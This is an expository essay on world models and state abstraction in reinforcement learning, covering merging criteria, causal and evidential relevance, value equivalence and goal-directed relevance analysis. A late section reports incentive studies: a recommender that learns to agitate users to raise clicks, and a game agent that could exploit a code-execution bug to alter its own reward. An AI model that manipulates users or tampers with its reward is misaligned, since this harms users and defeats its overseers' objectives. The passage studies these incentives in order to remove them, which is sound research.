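# Which distinctions a bounded agent's world model must preserve: causal and evidential relevance

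## World models, distinctions and the two kinds of relevance

A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict how outcomes depend on its actions. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a program, and the model may be a simulator built by engineers or a by-product of training. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and use them to try out actions before taking them. Since then, researchers in robotics, video generation and reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns from rewards) have given the name to very different systems. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that researchers still disagree about what such a model should predict. It defines a world model as a compression of the world's state transitions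 under finite computational resources.

Every world model leaves things out. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) gives the example of a model of the atmosphere that captures only what matters for a weather forecast. The model does not have to be a separate component, since *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a procedure that extracts one, with bounded error, from the agent's way of choosing actions alone. Any limited agent faces the question of which differences between situations its model should keep. Broadly, a difference can be worth keeping because it changes what the agent's actions bring about, or because it is evidence about something else that does.

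### Why an agent must merge situations

A bounded agent has too little memory, computation or data to represent its whole environment. All physical agents are bounded. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) lists three limits on every machine: finite memory, a finite rate of processing, and a finite channel between the agent and its surroundings. Under those limits the agent cannot keep a separate internal state for each state of the world. Even a toy world can have too many states, since thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion combinations.

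The agent is also part of the world it models, which would limit its model even if memory were abundant. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the environment she acts on, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. This also undermines standard Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a large collection of complete hypotheses about the world and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot hold even one complete hypothesis, so the true world is not among the hypotheses she starts with.

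Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, turn this into a theorem. They treat the environment as a computation that can run any program, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between black and white according to the colours of their neighbours. The agent is then a program running in a finite patch of the grid. They prove that the agent's finite internal state space limits its capacity, so some sequences of inputs and outputs are beyond it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can in principle enlarge the agent until its capacity exceeds the environment's. An embedded agent can grow too, but the environment always has the greater capacity. The theorem shows that the agent must leave out some distinctions, but not which ones.

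### A model as a partition

An agent merges two situations when it gives them the same internal state, so that it predicts and acts alike in both. Its internal states therefore divide all possible situations into classes, which form a partition. A distinction is a difference between two situations that the model represents by placing them in separate classes. The function that maps detailed situations to the smaller set of classes is called a state abstraction. Merging some of these classes produces a coarsening of the partition.

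Decision theorists have long left out distinctions that don't affect the outcomes of an agent's options. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, retell Leonard Savage's example of John, who has to finish an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth is unbroken. John can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer to inspect it first. Savage uses only two states of the world, one where the sixth egg is good and one where it is rotten. Breaking the egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette in the first state and ruins five good eggs in the second. Throwing it away gives a five-egg omelette either way, but wastes a good egg in the first state. Using the saucer gives a six-egg omelette in the first state and a five-egg omelette in the second, with a saucer to wash in both. Each state covers countless possible kitchens,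 but John loses nothing by grouping them together, because no other fact about the kitchen changes what his three options lead to.

Appearance is a poor guide to which situations can be merged without harm. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the same Shanghai laboratory, gives the example of a drawer that is merely shut and one held by a latch, which look the same but respond differently to the same pull. In its converse example, the logo on a cup does not matter for predicting whether the cup will spill, but a logo may matter a great deal for identifying a chemical reagent.

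*Tycho* (2026), a paper on agents that write programs to model unfamiliar puzzle games, gives a stricter rule. Two records of past interaction need different internal states whenever some sequence of actions, permitted after both, would lead to different evidence, costs or outcomes. The proof is that a shared state would force the model to make the same prediction for both records under that sequence, and the prediction would be wrong for at least one of them. Aliasing means giving two situations the same internal state when they call for different predictions or actions.

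The rule is demanding because it covers all permitted action sequences, including ones the agent could never work out or remember how to perform. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) relaxes it by admitting only tests that some controller of limited size could carry out. If no such controller can tell two situations apart, none can exploit the difference, so agents of that size can treat the two situations as the same.

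### States, histories and regret

The usual mathematical setting for these questions is the Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto list its parts in *Partial Observability*: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

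In an MDP the agent sees the state, but in a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, it sees only an observation whose probability depends on the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is the standard treatment for artificial intelligence and draws on techniques from operations research. The agent has only its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far. It cannot sort situations by facts that have never reached it, so its partition is a partition of histories. From the history it can compute a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states. Zhu points out that even an agent that sees the full physical state may need its history if it does not know the laws of its environment, because past transitions are evidence about those laws.

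A policy is a rule that maps each history to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Its value is the total reward it earns on average, and its regret is how far that value falls below the best possible value.

Take a robot that has to reach an upper floor. It can ride the lift, which earns +10 if the lift works and −10 if it is broken, or climb the stairs, which earns +4 in either case. The lift works with probability 0.8. Beside its door is a lamp, which is green with probability 0.9 if the lift works and with probability 0.2 if it is broken; otherwise it is red. The corridor wall has a colour too, unrelated to all of this. In POMDP terms the lift's condition is the hidden state, and the robot observes the lamp and the wall. (The textbook example of a POMDP is similar. In the version that *POMDP Tutorial* presents, a tiger waits on the left or on the right, and an agent that listens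 hears the correct side with probability 0.85.)

A robot that ignores the lamp expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 from the lift, more than it expects from the stairs. If the lift works with probability p, its expected value is 20p − 10, so the lift is better than the stairs exactly when p is above 0.7.

If the robot looks at the lamp, it sees green with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The lamp is green and the lift works with probability 0.72, so a green lamp raises the chance that the lift works to 0.72 / 0.76, or about 0.947. When the lamp is red, the chance is 0.08 / 0.24, or one third, which is far below the threshold.

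| What the robot uses | How often it occurs | Chance the lift works | Value of the lift | Value of the stairs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lamp | always | 0.8 | 6 | 4 | lift |
| Green lamp | 0.76 | 0.947 | 8.95 | 4 | lift |
| Red lamp | 0.24 | 0.333 | −3.33 | 4 | stairs |

The policy "lift on green, stairs on red" is worth 0.76 × 8.95 + 0.24 × 4 = 7.76. A robot whose model merges the two lamp colours therefore gets 1.76 less per trip, which is its regret against the best policy that uses the same sensors. A robot that could inspect the lift itself would get 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, so the lamp-reading policy has a regret of 1.04 against that standard. Adding the wall colour to the model would double the number of classes but leave the value at 7.76.

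### Observing and intervening

Suppose the robot also carries a pot of green paint. When the lamp is green, the lift works 94.7 per cent of the time, but painting the lamp green would not repair a broken lift. Conditional probabilities alone do not distinguish seeing a green lamp from making the lamp green, because they describe which things occur together and do not determine what would happen if something outside the system intervened.

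Galles and Pearl (1997) give a formal account in *Axioms of causal relevance*. Their causal models have background variables, whose values come from outside the system, and internal variables. Each internal variable has one function, which computes its value from its direct causes and the background variables. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the model's causal graph. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally sets X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. Observing that X = x leaves all the functions unchanged and only rules out background values that would have given X a different value.

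Their example is a garden sprinkler. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, and both rain and the sprinkler make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. Someone who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. Someone who turns it on cannot infer either from the fact that it is running, and their action affects only whether the pavement is wet and slippery.

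In the robot's case one arrow runs from the lift's condition to the lamp and another from the lift's condition to the payoff, which also depends on the route. Looking at the lamp leaves both arrows in place, and P(works | lamp = green) is 0.947. Painting it cuts the arrow into the lamp, and P(works | do(lamp = green)) stays at 0.8. A robot that painted the lamp and then read it as usual would expect 8.95 from the lift and on average receive 6. (If it had noticed a red lamp before painting, the chance would stay at one third, since paint does not erase what the robot has already learned.)

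A model can fit every observation perfectly and still be wrong about interventions. The section *Causal Models* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* describes a light that is on when two switches are both up or both down. The logical formula for this treats the light and the switches symmetrically, since any two of them determine the third. But flipping one switch changes the light and never moves the other switch, and the formula does not represent this difference. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires a model's predictions to change with the action in a way that reflects the action's consequences, rather than a correlation in passively recorded data.

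A feature has causal relevance when changing it would change an outcome the agent cares about under some course of action. It has evidential relevance when learning its value changes what the agent should expect about something that matters, given what it already knows. Galles and Pearl make the same distinction in terms of irrelevance. They separate variables whose change would not affect another variable from variables whose discovery would not alter our beliefs about it, and show that the two kinds of irrelevance obey different axioms. For any fixed route, the lamp has no causal relevance to the robot's payoff, but it can still affect the payoff by changing which route the robot's policy selects. If a prankster painted the lamp red without the robot knowing, the robot would climb the stairs on every trip and earn 4.

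### The roles a feature can play

In the example, the robot's position is a controllable feature, since the robot's actions change it. The lift's condition is a background condition, which the robot cannot change but which affects the result of riding the lift. The lamp is an indicator, a feature that provides evidence about an outcome without causing it. The wall colour is none of these, so the robot can ignore it.

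These labels describe roles, and one feature may play several. With the paint in hand, the robot can control the lamp as well as read it, though once it controls the lamp it can no longer read it. A robot with a spanner might be able to change the lift's condition, which would then be a controllable feature rather than a background condition. The robot's own position is controllable and can also serve as evidence, because a robot that steps out on the upper floor has learned that the lift works.

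Relevance also depends on the agent's goals, its available actions and what it already knows. If the robot's task were to report the colour of the corridor, the wall would be the only feature worth modelling. If the stairs earned −5 instead of +4, the robot would take the lift even on red, where it expects −3.33. The lamp would still be evidence about the outcome but would no longer affect the choice. A robot that has just watched the lift carry someone up can learn nothing more from the lamp.

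Knowing one feature can also make an otherwise useless one useful. Suppose the electrician wired the lamp backwards in corridors with blue walls, so that a red lamp there means the lift works. The wall colour alone carries no evidence about the lift, so a robot that checked features one at a time would discard it. But the robot needs the wall colour to tell whether a red lamp means the lift is working or broken.

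## Fixing the questions the model must answer

Whether the robot can ignore the wall colour depends on its task. We can call a feature irrelevant only after fixing the actions available to the agent, the outcomes that matter, how far ahead to look, how much error to accept, and which tasks the model has to serve.

The distinctions a model must preserve depend on the agent's available actions and on the outcomes that matter to it. A robot too wide for the lift, for instance, has no use for the lamp beside the lift door. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that has to reach the far end of a wide, empty hallway. On a grid N cells wide and M cells long, its sideways position makes no difference, so M abstract states can replace N × M detailed ones. An agent with a different goal, such as finding a socket on the left-hand wall, could not use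 that abstraction.

Sometimes the question is a forecast rather than a decision. A model that only has to predict what a robot will earn if it always climbs the stairs can ignore the lamp, since the answer is 4 either way. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) gives separate irrelevance conditions for evaluating a given policy. One of them compares the values of actions under that policy rather than under the best one.

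The horizon determines whether slow effects matter. A half-empty battery may not affect a single trip but can ruin a day of trips. In most of the mathematics, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the horizon by multiplying a reward n steps away by γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 fifty steps ahead adds only about 0.05 to the total, so dropping a distinction that affects only this reward loses little.

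Which distinctions the model must keep also depends on how much loss the designer will accept. The robot lost 1.76 per trip when the two lamp colours were merged, so a designer can drop the lamp if a loss of 2 is acceptable, but not if the limit is 1. A designer who accepts no loss may be unable to merge anything. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out that exact methods don't help in an environment where every situation differs at least slightly from every other.

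The range of tasks is the easiest of the five to forget. In an example from *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, someone walking from the bedroom to the kitchen can ignore where their car is. They will need to know where it is if their next task is to drive to work.

### Five criteria for merging

In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman surveyed the merging rules that researchers had proposed for Markov decision processes and defined five criteria, which run from strict to loose. The definitions use the value of an action. Q^π(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. Q\*(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards, and V\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s, a) over all actions. Each criterion is a condition that two states s₁ and s₂ must meet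 before an abstraction may put them in the same class. In Abel's formal statement, lightly adapted, they are:

1. Rewards and transitions: for every action a, R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and for every class C the total probability of moving into C is the same from both states, so that Σ T(s₁, a, s′) = Σ T(s₂, a, s′), summing over all s′ in C.
2. Values of all policies: Q^π(s₁, a) = Q^π(s₂, a) for every action a and every policy π.
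3. Optimal action values: Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a.
4. Best action with its value: the same action is optimal in both states, and V\*(s₁) = V\*(s₂).
5. Best action only: the same action is optimal in both states.

Bisimulation preserves rewards and transitions. It compares the probabilities of reaching each class of states rather than each individual state, because it doesn't matter which member of a class the agent reaches. Preserving the values of all policies is a slightly weaker requirement. Suppose every action in s₁ earns 1 immediately and nothing later, while every action in s₂ earns nothing immediately and 1/γ one step later. Both states are worth 1 under every policy, so they have the same policy values but different immediate rewards.

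Li, Walsh and Littman proved that any abstraction that meets one criterion also meets all the looser ones. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, qualify this result for the strictest criterion, since equal rewards and transitions guarantee equal values only for policies that treat merged states alike. For example, if each cell of one room is merged with the matching cell of an identical room, a policy that heads for the exit in one room and walks in circles in the other will still earn different amounts of reward in the two.

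The looser criteria are easiest to compare with numbers. Suppose the robot can see that the lift works, and let a pair of numbers give its optimal action values for the lift and the stairs, in that order. The pair is (10, 4) on an ordinary day, (10, 2) if the stairs are wet, and (8, 4) if the lift is slow. A robot that needs only the best action and its value can merge (10, 4) with (10, 2), because it will ride the lift and earn 10 in both. It cannot merge them if it must preserve all the optimal action values, because the stairs are worth 4 in one state and 2 in the other. The states (10, 4) and (8, 4) have the same best action but different values for it, so the robot can merge them only under the loosest criterion, which preserves just the best action.

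The taxi domain, a standard test problem, shows how many states the loosest criterion can eliminate. Jong and Stone (2005) use it for their experiments in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. A taxi on a 5 × 5 grid collects a passenger from one of four places and delivers them to one of four destinations. The taxi's position, the passenger's position (including "in the taxi") and the destination together give 500 states. Until the taxi has picked up the passenger, the destination doesn't affect which way to drive, so ignoring it would reduce the 400 waiting states to 100. But every step has a reward of −1 and a distant destination means a longer trip, so the destination does affect the value of each waiting state, and none of the stricter criteria would allow ignoring it.

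### What planning and learning can still find

A planner that works with merged states needs rewards and transition probabilities for whole classes, which Abel constructs as weighted averages over the members of each class. Averaging (10, 4) and (10, 2) gives 10 for the lift and something between 2 and 4 for the stairs, so the best action and its value are both correct. Averaging (10, 4) and (8, 4) gives the lift a value between 8 and 10, and the robot still correctly rides the lift. But when the robot has to choose earlier between a route to the fast lift and a route to the slow one, the model gives both destinations the same value.

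Jong and Stone give a small counterexample in which a model that merges two states can represent the optimal policy, but planning with the model does not find that policy. At the start an agent can take action A, which earns 0 and leads to a good room, or action B, which earns 1 and leads to a poor room. In the good room either action earns 3. In the poor room A earns 0 and B earns 1. The episode ends after one action in either room. B is an optimal choice in both rooms, so the loosest criterion allows the agent to merge them. Both starting actions then lead to the same abstract state, with some value v. A looks worth 0 + v and B looks worth 1 + v, so the agent picks B whatever v is, even though A is actually worth 3 in total and B is worth 2.

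Learning by trial and error gives nearly the same results. Q-learning estimates each action's value and, after each step, moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates the theorems for both methods. The table combines these theorems with the lift example.

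| Criterion | (10, 4) and (10, 2) | (10, 4) and (8, 4) | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | separate | separate | optimal | optimal |
| Values of all policies | separate | separate | optimal | optimal |
| Optimal action values | separate | separate | optimal | optimal |
| Best action with its value | may merge | separate | optimal | optimal choices, but the estimates may never settle |
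| Best action only | may merge | may merge | can fail | can fail |

*Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019), which applies the action-value criterion to a robot arm, lists the conditions for Q-learning's guarantees: the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, its learning steps must shrink at a suitable rate, and the weighting of states within each class must stay fixed.

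If the agent preserves only the best action and its value, Q-learning converges when the agent's behaviour is fixed but may not converge otherwise. The lift example suggests why. The estimate for the stairs averages wet and dry days, and the mix can shift as the robot changes its behaviour. The shift does not harm the robot's choice, because the estimate stays between 2 and 4 while the lift is worth 10.

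Even the loosest criterion can be useful. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which looks for a good policy directly instead of calculating values first, may still work with it. Jong and Stone merge states only within an option, an extended action with its own policy that runs for several steps. The agent ignores the feature while following the option but sees the full state when choosing what to do next, so it can learn to avoid options in which ignoring the feature does harm.

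### Value equivalence

All five criteria sort states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sort models instead, and make the intended use of a model part of the definition. Many planning methods work by repeating a single calculation, the Bellman update. It takes a function v that assigns a number to each state, usually a guess at how good the state is, and looks one step ahead under a policy π:

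T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

where A is the action that π selects and S′ is the state that follows. (T_π is an update here, not a transition function.) Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if they give the same update for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱. They may disagree about everything else.

Suppose an action leads to state B or state C with equal probability, and v(B) = 2, v(C) = 6 and v(D) = 4. A model that has the right reward but always predicts D is wrong about every transition, yet it gives the correct update for v, since the average of 2 and 6 is 4. If a second function is added to 𝒱, equal to 1 in state D and 0 everywhere else, the model fails, because it predicts D with certainty when the true chance of reaching D is zero.

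As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain acceptable. Grimm and colleagues prove that with all policies and all functions, only the true model remains, or none if the agent cannot represent it. They also bound how fast the set of acceptable models shrinks when the rewards are known. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a model of the transitions has 39,600 free parameters. Four policies, one for each action, and ten independent functions leave at most 36,000 of them free. Determining them all takes 100 independent functions, as many as there are states. An agent that needs only a few value functions can therefore be wrong about most of its environment's dynamics and still plan correctly.

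Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a model, ignores which questions the model must answer. It selects the model that makes the observed transitions most probable, which is a compromise across every possible use. Grimm and colleagues prove that it can miss a value-equivalent model even when the agent can represent one. In their experiments, an agent gathered data by acting at random, fitted a model of limited capacity, learned a policy from the model and tried the policy in the real environment. On a grid world with four rooms and a simple game called catch, the value-equivalent models did better than the maximum-likelihood ones in every comparison, especially when capacity was tight. They also did better on cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and both the model and the value functions were neural networks. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), also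 notes that classical model learning may model irrelevant parts of the environment because it ignores what the model is for.

Value equivalence also covers cases with no obvious partition of states. Grimm and colleagues show that when an agent does merge states and stores one value per class, 𝒱 need only contain functions that are constant within each class. That agent then cannot distinguish two models that have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving between classes. The designer must still choose Π and 𝒱, however, and a bad choice does as much harm as a bad partition. Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, may perform well partly because its training covers many policies and functions.

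### One task or many

An agent with several tasks can safely merge two situations only if none of the tasks requires it to distinguish them. The robot that goes upstairs must track the lamp, and the robot that reports on the corridor must track the wall colour. Either task alone requires two classes, but a robot that does both needs four. Adding a task can split classes but never merge them, so a model that must serve every conceivable task has to keep every distinction.

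Walsh and colleagues turn this into a procedure for an agent that will face new tasks from a known family. The agent solves a sample of tasks, finds which features each one needs under the chosen criterion, and keeps any feature that at least one task needs. It then solves new tasks using only those features.

The test case is a grid world with two extra features, a colour and a counter, which each have d possible values. The agent can raise either at any time, but neither helps it reach its goal. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, while the penalty for raising the colour grows with the colour's current value. Under the action-value criterion, which preserves all the optimal action values, the agent must keep the colour because it affects the penalty for an action the agent should never take. If only the best action and its value must be preserved, the agent can drop both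 features and keep just its two coordinates. With d = 100, each location has 10,000 combinations of colour and counter. The first criterion reduces these to 100, and the second reduces them to one. The loosest criterion also removes one of the coordinates, and planning then gives a suboptimal policy.

The guarantee holds only when the sample of tasks is large. Walsh and colleagues warn that after a small sample, or on a rare task, the agent may need a feature it has discarded. A single unusual task in the sample also forces the agent to keep a feature that the other tasks never use.

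An agent that always knows which task it is doing can also use a different abstraction for each task. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* does this within a single large problem by dividing it into subtasks, and proves that learning can still converge to an optimal policy. The person walking to the kitchen can leave the car out of that subtask and bring it back for the drive to work, but the agent as a whole still has to keep track of the car.

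### Small models and reusable ones

A loose criterion can discard a distinction that the robot needs when its options change. Suppose there is also a ramp, which earns 3, and the lift closes for repairs. While the lift was running, a robot that preserved only the best action and its value could treat wet and dry stairs as the same. Now it should climb the stairs when they are dry, for 4, and use the ramp when they are wet, because wet stairs earn only 2. It can't choose this way because its model no longer distinguishes wet stairs from dry ones.

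Preserving all the optimal action values would have prevented the robot's failure at the foot of the stairs, but not necessarily an earlier one in the corridor outside, where it chooses between the lobby and the ramp. With the lift running, the lobby was worth 10 and the ramp 3 whether the stairs were wet or dry, so the criterion let the robot merge those two cases in the corridor. With the lift closed, the lobby is worth 4 or 2 depending on the stairs, so the robot needs the distinction it discarded to choose correctly. Preserving the values of all policies would have kept that distinction, because one of those policies enters the lobby and climbs the stairs.

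A change of rewards is more likely to make the model inadequate. A value is the total reward the agent will earn, so values that are equal under the old rewards may differ under new ones. A model that preserves transitions between classes can still be used with a new reward, provided that the reward is the same for all members of each class. Even the strictest criterion lets the robot discard the wall colour under the original rewards, so the robot could not do a new task that required it to report the colour. New actions can also make the model inadequate, since a robot that acquires a spanner may need to know which part of the lift is broken.

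Stricter requirements make the model larger. If the stairs become slightly less rewarding with every drop of water, a model that preserves rewards needs a separate class for each degree of wetness, even if the robot never takes the stairs. In *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) call preserving the full dynamics a strong requirement and note that an agent often needs only a particular property, such as its value function or its optimal policy. In *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) consider exact preservation of rewards and transitions too restrictive for many practical problems. They prove that optimal policies are still preserved under a weaker condition, in which the value of each abstract state is a weighted average of the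 values of detailed states.

Strict criteria do remove some things completely. Luo and colleagues study environments in which the state has two parts, one relevant to the task and one made of noise that changes by its own rules and never affects the rewards, like a video playing behind a robot. In these environments, an agent can preserve rewards and transitions while dropping the noise entirely, however complicated it is. Strict criteria are wasteful mainly when details affect rewards or transitions only in ways the agent will never have reason to care about.

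For a single task that will not change, preserving the best action and its value is a reasonable standard, and it gives the smallest models for which Walsh and colleagues can guarantee optimal planning. An agent that expects some of its actions to become unavailable should preserve the values of all policies. If its goals may also change, it should preserve transitions, and the designer should list in advance the features that future rewards could depend on, because no criterion will preserve a feature missing from the list.

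## Finding what the agent's actions can change

After fixing the questions, the designer finds the causally relevant features. Two procedures can do this without simulating every possible future. One follows arrows in a diagram of a single decision, and the other starts from a goal and works backward through the actions that could bring it about. Both take a causal model as input, so they can shrink a model that is too large but cannot add missing causes.

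### Value of control

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with a decision node, where the agent chooses, and utility nodes, whose total it tries to maximise. An arrow from a feature to the decision means that the agent observes that feature before choosing. In the lift example, the decision is the route and the utility is the payoff. Arrows run from the lift's condition to the lamp, from the lamp and the wall colour to the route, and from the route and the lift's condition to the payoff.

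A feature X has positive value of control if the agent could earn more by setting X as well as making its usual decision:

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g]

Here π is the agent's policy, U is total utility, and g is a new rule for setting X that uses only the inputs the old rule had. The lamp-reading robot earns 7.76 per trip. If it could also make the lift work every time, it would earn 10, so control over the lift's condition is worth 2.24. Control over the lamp is worth 1.04, because a lamp that was always right would be as good as inspecting the lift.

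The path test for value of control needs no numbers. The first step is to delete the arrow into the decision from any observation that has no value of information, such as the wall colour. A feature then passes the test if a chain of arrows leads forward from it to a utility node. Everitt and colleagues prove that a feature that passes has positive value of control for some choice of probabilities and payoffs, and that a feature that fails has zero value of control for every choice.

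The lift's condition and the lamp both pass, but for different reasons. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), separates the two cases with the example of a program that recommends a calorie intake based on a step counter. Physical activity affects the user's fitness directly. Better firmware for the counter helps only by making the program's information more accurate, so its chain of arrows to fitness passes through the program's decision. A feature is causally relevant only if it has a chain that avoids the decision, so the lift's condition is causally relevant and the lamp is not.

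### Instrumental control incentives

A feature can have value of control even if the agent cannot affect it. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) note that a chess program would always benefit from being able to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could bring this about. They and Everitt's group add a second test to find the features an agent can influence through its decision.

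Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy. Leave its decision as it is, but give X the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some alternative d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this substitution changes its expected utility, given what it has observed, under every optimal policy:

E[U with X as it would be under d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

The substitution isolates the part of the decision's effect that passes through X. Such an incentive is possible if and only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through X to a utility node.

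Background conditions pass the first test but fail the second. The lift's condition affects the payoff, but no arrow leads from the route to it. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Student illness and the number of graduate students both affect attendance, and through it test results, so the lecturer would gain from controlling either. The decision changes attendance, but not illness or the number of graduate students.

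A feature that fails the second test may still belong in the model. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class and should consider that number because it changes the effect of putting the lecture online. The second test identifies the features the agent can control, but the model must also include the background conditions that determine what controlling them achieves.

### The content-recommendation example

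Everitt and colleagues apply both tests to a program that chooses posts for a user and tries to maximise clicks. The program has a model of the user's initial opinions. The posts it selects may change those opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the resulting opinions.

| Feature | Can have value of control | Can have an instrumental control incentive | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | yes | no | background condition |
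| Model of the original opinions | yes, by improving the choice of posts | no | indicator |
| Influenced opinions | yes | yes | controllable feature |
| Clicks | yes | yes | outcome |

Invented numbers can illustrate the second test. Suppose a calm user clicks on 50 per cent of calm posts and 40 per cent of inflammatory ones. Inflammatory posts agitate the user, and an agitated user clicks on 60 per cent of them, so the best policy is to show inflammatory posts. If the program showed those posts but the user had the opinions that calm posts would have produced, the click rate would fall from 60 to 40 per cent. The program therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Without the change in opinions, inflammatory posts would get fewer clicks than calm ones.

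The proposed remedy is to reward the program for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The influenced opinions then have no arrow into the utility node. With the invented numbers, inflammatory posts score 40 and calm posts 50, so the program shows calm posts. It can also leave the influenced opinions out of its world model, because they no longer affect its reward.

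### Missing arrows

The remedy fails if the real system contains an influence that the diagram omits. Carey and colleagues warn that the click predictor's estimates must not include the effect of changed opinions. If engineers train it on users whom earlier posts have agitated, it may predict 60 per cent for inflammatory posts, and the program will go back to showing them. Carey and colleagues suggest training the predictor on users who have each seen only one post.

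Another case, from the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, is a question-answering system that forecasts share prices. If people trade on its answer, they change the price, and a trusted forecast of bankruptcy could ruin a company by frightening its investors. A designer might miss this effect by drawing the system as a pure predictor, with no arrow from its answer to the world. The paper also describes a Super Mario game in which certain sequences of moves make the game run arbitrary code. An agent might use such a sequence to alter its own reward, though a diagram drawn from the rules of the game would show no way to do so.

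The path tests can also flag too many features, since a chain of arrows shows only that an influence is possible. This is usually less harmful than flagging too few, because an unnecessary arrow takes up some memory, while a missing one can lead the agent to drop a feature it needs. A designer who is unsure whether an arrow belongs should therefore include it.

### Working backward from a goal

The tests above apply to a single decision. For a task with dozens of steps, planning researchers instead specify a start state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has effects, a cost and a precondition that must hold before the agent can take the action.

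The standard method is back-chaining. The planner marks the variables in the goal as relevant, then every action that changes one of them, then the variables in those actions' preconditions, and so on until it finds nothing new. It discards the rest. Haslum, Helmert and Jonsson (2013), in *Safe, Strong and Tractable Relevance Analysis for Planning*, say such an analysis should be safe, find most of what is irrelevant, and run fast. A safe analysis preserves the existence of a plan and the lowest possible cost. They argue that these aims conflict, and that back-chaining is safe and fast but too weak to help with most problems.

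Haslum and colleagues' method identifies which ways of changing a variable a plan could need. Suppose a van can take a parcel straight to its destination or through a depot. Going through the depot takes more steps and requires a key. Any plan that uses the depot could use the direct trip instead, so the planner can discard the depot trip, and the key as well if nothing else requires it. An exact version of this analysis did not finish within the time limit on 54 per cent of the test problems. Haslum and colleagues therefore group similar paths, which makes the analysis fast but keeps some irrelevant actions. In three of their four test domains, it removed more than half of the actions in most problems. The planner solved 9.9 per cent more problems, and on those it could already solve, total time fell by 64 per cent.

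### Task scoping

Fishman, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Task Scoping*, call a model that must serve many tasks an open-scope model. Their method keeps the large model in storage and extracts a smaller one for each task, which saves computation rather than memory. The steps are:

1. Treat the goal as the precondition of an imaginary final action, and start with that action as the only relevant one.
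2. Group relevant actions that cost the same and have the same effects on the relevant variables. The precondition of a group holds whenever the precondition of any member holds.
3. List the facts that are true at the start and involve no variable that a relevant action changes. These facts are guaranteed.
4. Find the parts of the preconditions that the guaranteed facts do not ensure, and mark their variables as relevant.
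5. Mark every action that changes a relevant variable as relevant, and return to step 2. Stop when a round adds no new variables.

In their example from the video game Minecraft, an agent starts with nothing and is not hungry. Its goal is to have an axe and not be hungry. In the first round, "not hungry" is guaranteed but "has an axe" is not, so the axe and the action of making one become relevant. Making an axe requires a stick and a stone, which the agent lacks, so the second round adds both, along with the actions that collect them. The third round adds nothing, so the procedure discards food, hunger and eating. Back-chaining would have kept all three, because hunger appears in the goal, eating changes hunger, and eating requires food.

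Step 2 matters when two actions are interchangeable. Suppose the goal is only to collect food. If the agent is not hungry, it can hunt, which makes it hungry. If it is hungry, it can gather. Both actions add one unit of food at the same cost. Grouped together, they have the precondition "hungry or not hungry", which is always true, so the planner can ignore hunger.

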